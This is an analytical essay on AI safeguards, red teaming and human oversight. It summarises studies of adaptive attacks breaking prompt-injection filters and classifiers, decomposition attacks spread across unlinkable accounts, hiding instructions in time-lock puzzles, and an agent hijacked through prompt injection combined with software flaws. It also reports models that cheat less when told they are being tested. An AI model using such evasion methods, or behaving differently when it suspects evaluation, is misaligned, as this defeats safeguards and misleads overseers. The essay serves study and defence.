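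- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of prompt injection. Its success rate for attackers went from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard is a separate classifier that looks for prompt injections. It held up better than three similar filters, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method, and 95% with it.

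On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break these defences, not the resources an attack would need, and deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Three of the four filters they tested were small classifiers, and the automated attack had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a careful company would hide. They still consider filters worth having, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

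Commercial safeguards are also vulnerable to automated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The only feedback the method used was whether the classifier had flagged each attempt. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's.

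The attack was harder than those prices suggest. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. It also needed 660,000 queries for Anthropic's system and 800,000 for OpenAI's, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered a classifier that often would probably lose the account long before the attack worked. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a better classifier for single requests may not be enough.

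### Low break rates and determined attackers

The best current models resist most individual attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
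| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a break rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a 2025 contest on agents, run with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The two contests used different tasks and models, so the fall from 3.4% to 2.8% is weak evidence of progress.

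An attempt in this contest is a single message, and attackers can send as many as they like, so a 2.8% break rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once by the 25th message. Even at Terra's 0.3% rate, reaching those odds would take only about 230 messages.

The contest shows that real attempts are far from independent. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, so if only luck mattered, nearly everyone should have broken a model. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, did, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Skill and persistence evidently matter a great deal. The average rate therefore overstates the risk from most people who might try to misuse a model, and greatly understates the risk from the few who are good at it.

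The rate also doesn't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it or give it to someone with no skill. But a successful attack in a contest may produce only a single bad answer.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Better safeguards could reduce all of these break rates. But there are theoretical arguments that filters can't be enough, however good they become.

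One limit of technical safeguards is that people can divide up a harmful task. Someone who wants a harmful program could separately request components that honest programmers also need, then assemble them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents, which a language model easily split into smaller tasks, usually about six each. If every piece is acceptable on its own, even a perfect classifier that looks at one request at a time will let them all through.

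The natural solution is to look at the requests together, as Anthropic does when it analyses a whole account's activity. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who avoids this by using several accounts that the company can't connect.

Three new accounts that ask for components A, B and C might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, any monitor must make the same decisions in both. Refusing risks turning away three innocent customers, while answering risks giving an attacker all three answers. More computing power won't help, because the monitor can't observe what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

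The monitor can still work well if honest users behave differently from attackers. Sun and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries, the result depends on how harmless requests for the same components are grouped. If these requests mostly come from established accounts, the company can treat new accounts with suspicion and inconvenience few people. If honest users also use new accounts, every improvement in security causes more false alarms.

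Even where a monitor would otherwise have the advantage, an attacker can overcome it by retrying. The attacker learns what gets through from each allowed or blocked request, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether its blocks were correct. For any fixed, low limit on false alarms, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 harmful tasks made up of 365 components, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The ten monitoring policies they tested included one that was told exactly which component each request would supply. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On types of task that were new to the monitors, attackers succeeded at least 99% of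 the time on the first attempt and always within two.

The argument is very strong within its assumptions, but those assumptions leave out a good deal. The attacker needs a supply of accounts that nobody can link, and either a model or enough knowledge to plan the task and put the pieces together. The experiment also used only tasks that software could check. Building a biological weapon may be harder to divide up, because some of the important steps are suspicious by themselves.

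Companies can also make these assumptions less likely to hold by verifying identities or making new accounts harder to open. Sun and colleagues recommend such measures, along with controlling how people use the answers. The argument shows that filtering requests is not enough for tasks like these, but vetting users could still help a lot.

### Filters that do less computing than the model

The other argument comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there can be harmful prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model it protects.

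Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to open. In the classic version, opening the puzzle means starting with a number x and squaring it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

x → x² → x⁴ → x⁸ → … → x^(2^t) (mod N)

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation. But N is the product of two secret primes, p and q, which the puzzle's creator knows. The creator can reach the answer quickly by first replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

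An attacker could lock a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with time for t squarings can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but if the cryptographic assumption holds, a filter without that time can't detect the instruction.

However, the theorem shows only that some model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues design one that searches its prompts for puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them, and no company would build such a model on purpose. They accept that the example is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones.

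*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) already provides some evidence of this. A simpler attack based on the same imbalance succeeded in 47 of 48 trials on four commercial chatbots. A reasoning model used as a filter detected the attack every time, but took about 70 times as long as a fast classifier.

That result suggests that a company could send only unreadable or oddly encoded prompts to a slow filter, since running it on every prompt would take too much computing power. This would still use some extra computing power, but it wouldn't block the many people who have innocent reasons to use codes. However, the fast filter would have to recognise which prompts are odd, and in the theorem's worst case it can't.

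The theorem for prompts also applies only to filters outside the model. The probes in Anthropic's newer system read the model's internal activity. Because a model has to decode a hidden instruction before it can follow it, a probe can use computation that the model has already done. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that safety needs access to the model's internals, but their results don't guarantee that a probe will succeed.

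A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the filter does more computing than the model, but only where harm is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. Detailed instructions for a weapon are usually much easier to recognise as harmful, so the theorem is less worrying for the kinds of misuse developers have concentrated on.

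### Open-weight models

An attacker doesn't need any of these attacks against an open-weight model. They can undo its refusals with a little cheap training and run it without the classifiers, and the developer can't later fix a weakness in copies that have already been downloaded.

Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some closed models have some of the same weaknesses, because their developers let customers train them further or use them without certain safeguards.

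Removing dangerous material from the data before training is one of the few safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model. UK AISI has seen early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but considers it unclear how precise or effective it can be in practice. The small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score is a reason for caution.

### Buying time

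UK AISI thinks safeguards can be worthwhile even if they don't stop all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so eventually somebody will release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which harmful uses become cheap and common. UK AISI calls the time gained an adaptation buffer. During that time, defenders can put the new ability to good use, and governments can strengthen laws and prepare for attacks.

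I think this is a much better standard than perfect security, but it makes the value of one company's safeguards depend on what other companies do. The buffer ends once a sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards becomes available. In July 2026, an attacker whom Sol refused could have turned to Grok 4.5. FAR.AI needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for that model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a figure of $24 for hacking alone. Sol's safeguards would then have helped only against attackers who needed something Grok couldn't do.

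Open-weight models also limit what safeguards can achieve. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Even if every closed model were perfectly secure, safeguards could keep a new hacking ability away from criminals for only about 4 to 7 months.

The reply is most convincing when only a few models have a dangerous ability, all of them have strong protection, and the likely attackers are amateurs. Hours of expert work and the risk of losing an account are serious obstacles to someone without the expertise, but they matter much less to a government or a well-organised criminal group. Even against amateurs, the protection can fail as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, and it returns only when the developer fixes the fault.

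How much the delay helps also depends on what defenders can do with it. In 4 to 7 months, software companies can find and repair many flaws, especially with early access to the same models. Developing a vaccine or building better public health systems often takes years, so the same delay would help less in biology.

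## What does red teaming add, and what can it not show?

The name "red teaming" comes from the US military. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and AI companies took it from them. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

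### Who attacks, and what they find

In 2025, OpenAI prepared to release ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and can connect to a user's other accounts. Several quite different teams attacked it, so it is a good case for comparing the teams.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one team of 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Each tried to score as highly as possible on a rubric based on OpenAI's analysis of how someone might make a biological weapon. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that seemed safe but worth a second look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk.

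Experts can tell whether an answer would work in a laboratory, whereas an attacker who knows no biology may be convinced by a confident but wrong answer. Experts also notice when a safeguard is too strict, which an automated attacker that only looks for harmful answers would never report. In 25 of their submissions, the experts reported that the agent had been needlessly cautious about harmless biology.

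But experts can't easily judge how much an answer would help a beginner. OpenAI tested this separately with contractors who had studied science or engineering other than biology. They took two one-hour quizzes about producing either anthrax or the toxin abrin, one with ChatGPT Agent and one without. On abrin, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. Given the margins of error, though, the gain on abrin could be nearly 15 points, so the agent may still have helped somewhat.

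Public contests bring in many more people, with more varied habits. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that people wouldn't all choose the same famous target. Participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of chats, so a contest's success rate means little unless the organisers say what they counted as an attempt.

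Contestants can also spend several messages setting up an attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier Gray Swan contest, gives the example of someone who talked an assistant into disclosing another patient's medical records. The contests now take place regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

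A crowd of testers tends to go where success is easiest. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time often kept attacking the same kind of risk because it produced harmful answers quickly. Harder subjects might then go untested.

Automated attackers are useful mainly because a developer can run them again after every change. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive, inconsistent and too hard to repeat often. It also warns that the rate at which automated attacks succeed may change from one session to the next, and that the test questions have to suit the product. A banking chatbot's score on general questions may be a poor guide to how it handles banking.

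In image recognition research, simple programs broke defences far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues note that this hasn't carried over to language models, where skilled people still regularly beat the programs. An automated attacker also maximises whatever score it is given, and a high score may not mean real harm. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

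Outside specialists at FAR.AI and government teams from UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also attacked ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some of the defences but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

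| Testers | Access and effort | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety experts | Early version of the product | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Inside information, four rounds of testing | 7 universal jailbreaks |
| CAISI | Early access, then the released product | 2 software flaws and a working attack that used them |

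The table shows how little OpenAI would have learned from any one team. The biologists, for example, were judging answers about weapons and would have had no reason to look for the software flaws that CAISI found. The table doesn't show which team was best, because they had different tasks.

### From a report to a repair

OpenAI repairs faults found after launch through what it calls a rapid remediation protocol. Reports of faults come from social media, its own scans of real traffic and a bug bounty, which invites researchers to submit faults. In the bounty for ChatGPT Agent, researchers had to complete several steps towards a harmful goal with a single jailbreak strategy.

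The next step is triage, in which staff check that they can reproduce the jailbreak and that the safeguards missed it. They may then patch the automated systems, change the written policy, add the attack to future tests or decide that the model needs retraining. OpenAI can update its filters quickly when it learns of a new attack, while retraining usually takes longer.

Triage also involves judging what counts as a fault. OpenAI dealt with all 16 of the experts' high-scoring submissions before launch, but it didn't patch all of them. In some cases, reviewers decided that the policy allowed the answer.

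The last step is a retest. Repeating the original attack shows whether the patch stops that attack. A good tester also tries variations, because an attacker will do the same when the original attack fails.

### UK AISI's work with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that in May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The testing was meant to continue from one product to the next.

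OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitors, which helped them work out why a monitor had missed an attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack one component at a time. It also suspended account bans, which would have interrupted the work.

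The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week from May until after the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also built special configurations for later tests, based on the institute's earlier findings.

Testers found the seven universal jailbreaks in four rounds before the July launch. The early rounds used an older model, o3, with older safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The system card, published on launch day, says that UK AISI would receive the updated system for further testing, so OpenAI released the product before the institute had finished checking the fixes.

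By September, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how its software enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses.

Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. UK AISI found configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI had to change the configuration, since a better classifier wouldn't have helped. The institute also used manual and automated methods to collect universal jailbreaks that worked on the monitors, and OpenAI used these to improve and measure the monitors. Retesting with known jailbreaks is a sensible way to check a fix, but a good score on them is little evidence that the monitors will stop new ones.

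By the end, a universal jailbreak for the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many flags. UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger than before. An outsider who tried to develop such an attack would probably be caught by OpenAI's usage monitoring and eventually lose their account.

This result depends on safeguards, red teaming and account enforcement together. The classifiers and monitors produce the flags. UK AISI's testing had helped OpenAI close some of the routes that raised few or no flags, including configurations that triggered no moderation, which left attackers with routes that raised more. Enforcement means that raising flags can get an attacker banned. Without bans, flags would only help the attacker, who could use each one as feedback to improve the next attempt. UK AISI's automated attack on GPT-5's input classifier later relied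 on this kind of feedback.

OpenAI also tested enforcement directly by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal review process. Everyone active during those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process can catch people who attack the system intensively, but weaker evidence that it can catch a patient attacker who spreads a few attempts over many accounts. OpenAI's system card lists the use of multiple accounts among the threats the company has to consider.

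UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so nobody has shown that an outsider would be banned before an attack succeeded. The institute also had information that a criminal wouldn't have, which probably made its attacks easier to find. It is reasonable to infer from these tests that an outsider would struggle, but the tests did not show this directly.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI studied a different danger, that an attacker could take over an honest user's agent. Its team used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product.

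The team found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first, CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. The team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time.

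A conventional security review might well have given those flaws a low priority, since they appeared useless on their own. A test that covered only prompt injection would have missed what an attacker could do after hijacking the agent. CAISI's team included specialists in both areas and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. An attack that depends on several steps fails if the developer blocks any one of them, and ordinary software flaws often have a definite repair, which may help explain the speed. But people were already using the product, so pre-release testing had missed the flaws.

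OpenAI's earlier measurements suggested that some kinds of prompt injection were harder to stop than others. The agent ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions on web pages that OpenAI created for the test. It ignored 95% in a separate test of its visual browser, based on scenarios that red teamers had found. When an attack required the agent to fetch sensitive data and send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters and confirmations around it.

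### What a clean result proves

Suppose that red teamers try n attacks and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability that all of them fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest break rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set the probability to 5% and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for a large n is:

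p ≈ 3/n

If n attempts all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the break rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An attacker who can keep trying could still succeed at that rate. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds on this rule, which two statisticians formalised in 1983. Kaur considers a tester who doesn't know which of two systems they are testing, one of which breaks twice as often as the other, and asks how much a clean result should change the tester's mind about which it is. The table converts Kaur's results for a run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, into changes in the odds.

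| Break rate of the worse system | Break rate of the better system | Factor by which 520 failed attacks raise the odds of the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 |

A red-teaming run that finds no failures is strong evidence that common failures are absent, but it is almost worthless for rare ones, because even the worse of two systems would usually pass. If the worse system fails twice as often as the better one, but less than about once in 72,000 attempts, then 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that testers have the better system. This matters most for catastrophic misuse, where even a very low failure rate could be unacceptable.

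Skilled attackers can test a system much better than a fixed list of prompts can. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. At a break rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would break 90% of both kinds of system, its failure provides no evidence about whether the system is safe.

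For the same reason, a pass or fail from UK AISI is of limited use. Its experts have broken every system they tried, so breaking another hardly distinguishes a strong system from a weak one. The number of hours they needed, or of flags they set off, is more informative.

The 3/n rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. This is usually the weakest assumption, because attackers can choose different ones. Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, did well only against a standard set of attacks. A tester could have used that set to calculate a very precise bound that was correct for those attacks but far too low for an attacker who adapted.

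### After the known faults are fixed

Attackers as a group can spend far more time looking for weaknesses than red teamers can. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns on its biological safeguards. That is a serious effort, but if a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny fraction of them could spend that many hours attacking it in a day.

The time red teamers take to find faults in a system no longer shows how hard it is to break once those faults are fixed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that after OpenAI fixed the faults that red teamers had found, nobody knew how hard it would be to find more. The repaired system should be harder to break, but only another round of testing can show by how much.

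That round should involve new attacks, because a repair may work only against the old ones. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called RPO, which uses known jailbreaks to optimise a protective instruction for the model. One of their automated attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. They tried three defences of this type and saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence. Defences that trained the model itself on known attacks had similar trouble with new ones.

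These were published research defences, whereas commercial developers can patch many parts of a system at once. OpenAI's later rounds with UK AISI suggest that repeated repairs can make new attacks harder to find. But a developer who fixes reported prompts one by one may leave much of the underlying weakness in place.

### Models that recognise tests

Red teaming also relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use, which has become harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

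A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought. Anthropic's audit tried to measure how often such awareness affected what Mythos 5.2 did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge model linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without knowing this.

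In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said the task was part of a test of its behaviour. With the same sentence added, cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make an unsafe model look fairly safe.

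Developers may be unintentionally making models more aware that they are being tested. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about their situation during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. It also acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

More test cases won't necessarily help. If a model behaves cautiously in the same way whenever it suspects a test, a thousand scenarios it recognises as tests mostly measure that behaviour. The results then all depend on the model's single decision to act as if it is being tested, which limits how much they can reveal together. Kaur makes this point formally.

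A model's ability to recognise a test probably distorts tests of misbehaviour more than tests of misuse. To find out whether an agent will overstep its instructions, testers need it to act naturally. In a jailbreak test, they are trying to force a harmful answer, and a separate classifier will label a given text the same way whether or not anyone is testing. The test could still overstate how reliably the model refuses if it refuses more often when a request resembles a test.

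### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that red teaming was too vaguely defined to support the promises companies and governments were making about it. A US executive order on AI had mentioned the practice eight times without specifying which risks it should cover, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. They concluded that treating red teaming as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

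Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. Many had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and some lasted only one round. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. They usually disclosed the cost of crowd workers but not of experts. The researchers relied on public information, so the companies may have done more than they reported, but outsiders had no way to check.

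One proposed remedy is a list of questions for anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise. The questions cover which version of the system the team will attack, what threat the team represents, whether its resources match a real attacker's, who is responsible for fixing the faults it finds and how anyone will know the fixes work.

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent answers many of these questions. The company described the threats it considered, the testers' qualifications and access, and the number of serious findings. It also explained how it handled fixes and which parts of the work it did with governments. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit NTI praised the detailed system card and the extensive external red teaming. The tests led to real changes in the product, which is good evidence that they were not only for show.

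Some of the 2024 criticism still applies. In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argued that the field focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglected the wider systems around them. CAISI's attack supports this criticism, because the damage came from the combination of model and software. But the attack also shows that some testers had already broadened their approach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft doing the same by imitating real attacks on complete products.

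External testing has become more common since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on UK AISI's tests and on outside red-teaming campaigns. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing and on the model's awareness of tests. In May 2026, more technology companies signed testing agreements with CAISI, as PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

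The criticism is therefore much weaker against the best published work of 2025 and 2026 than against the exercises of 2023. It still applies to a company that merely announces that experts have red-teamed its product, and to any claim that finding no problems rules out rare disasters.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell strong safeguards from easy tests. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the details of its prompt injection tests, since they could help attackers, and it kept parts of its internal safeguards report private for similar reasons. But readers then have to trust the company's account of how difficult the tests were. Government testers partly solve this problem because they can see material the public can't. However, OpenAI's agreements with both government institutes were voluntary, and the fullest account of what the testers found came from OpenAI.

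## How well do people oversee AI systems?

Red teamers can find a fault, but other people have to decide whether to fix it, whether to launch anyway, and what to do about anyone who exploits it. Human oversight covers at least five jobs, and the people doing them need different information and have very different amounts of time.

| Job | What the person must see | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Time available |
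|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | The action and its likely effects | What the user wanted, and whether anyone could undo the action | Refuse it or change it | Seconds |
| Reviewing flagged cases | The whole case and the reason for the flag | The rules, and enough of the subject to apply them | Clear the case, ban the user or escalate | Minutes |
| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now | What normal progress looks like | Stop the agent or redirect it | Until the harmful step finishes |
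| Investigating afterwards | Complete records of many cases | How the system works and what happened in the end | Find the cause and get it fixed | Days to months |
| Deciding on release | Test results and known faults | What the tests could have missed | Delay, restrict or refuse the release | Days to weeks |

The person who approves an action has the least time and often the least information. In the earlier example of the shared drive, the user would need to know whether anyone still used the folder and whether a backup existed, but the prompt showed only the delete command. Reviewers of flagged cases have more time, but they may have to guess at a user's intentions, as OpenAI's staff did when they reviewed the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Investigators have plenty of time, but they can work only from the records that someone kept.

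Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with what later turned out to be true.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had in fact made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results:

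| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The experiment can't show how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in hospitals, because no patient's health depended on the answers and real products make far fewer errors. Rarer errors would mislead people less often, but they might give people less reason to check.

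A smaller follow-up, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. For those scans, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience may therefore fully protect people from automation bias on some tasks, but 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

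People can also relax when software raises no alarm. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. When the AI had missed a cancer, they caught a median of 39% of cancers, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. This is worrying for anyone who reviews an AI agent's work after a monitor has passed it.

The evidence that training helps people oversee AI systems is weak. In one trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six cases. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen group, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

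In another experiment, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to machines. If it isn't, a second human reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may help less than one who judges the case separately.

### When a person and an AI decide together

Besides showing automation bias, people also reject good advice from AI systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to measure the overall effect. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

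The study measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

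One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design and AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. A little algebra shows how hard that is. Suppose an AI chooses correctly between two options with probability a, and a reviewer reverses a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. The combined accuracy is:

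a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

This is higher than a only if:

w/r > a/(1 − a)

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be at least 99 times as likely. As the AI improves, reviewers therefore have to get much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while seeing fewer mistakes to learn from.

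However, oversight has aims besides accuracy. If a needless refusal wastes a minute and a wrongly deleted database sets work back a month, a reviewer can be worth having even while making more mistakes than the AI alone would. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, mistakes didn't differ this much in severity, so the experiments are better evidence about people's judgement than about whether to have a reviewer.

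Most of those experiments also used older AI. Newer work by the meta-analysis team suggests that the problem is not fading, although *Confirmation bias (2025)* points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23. In *AutoAnalysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026)*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

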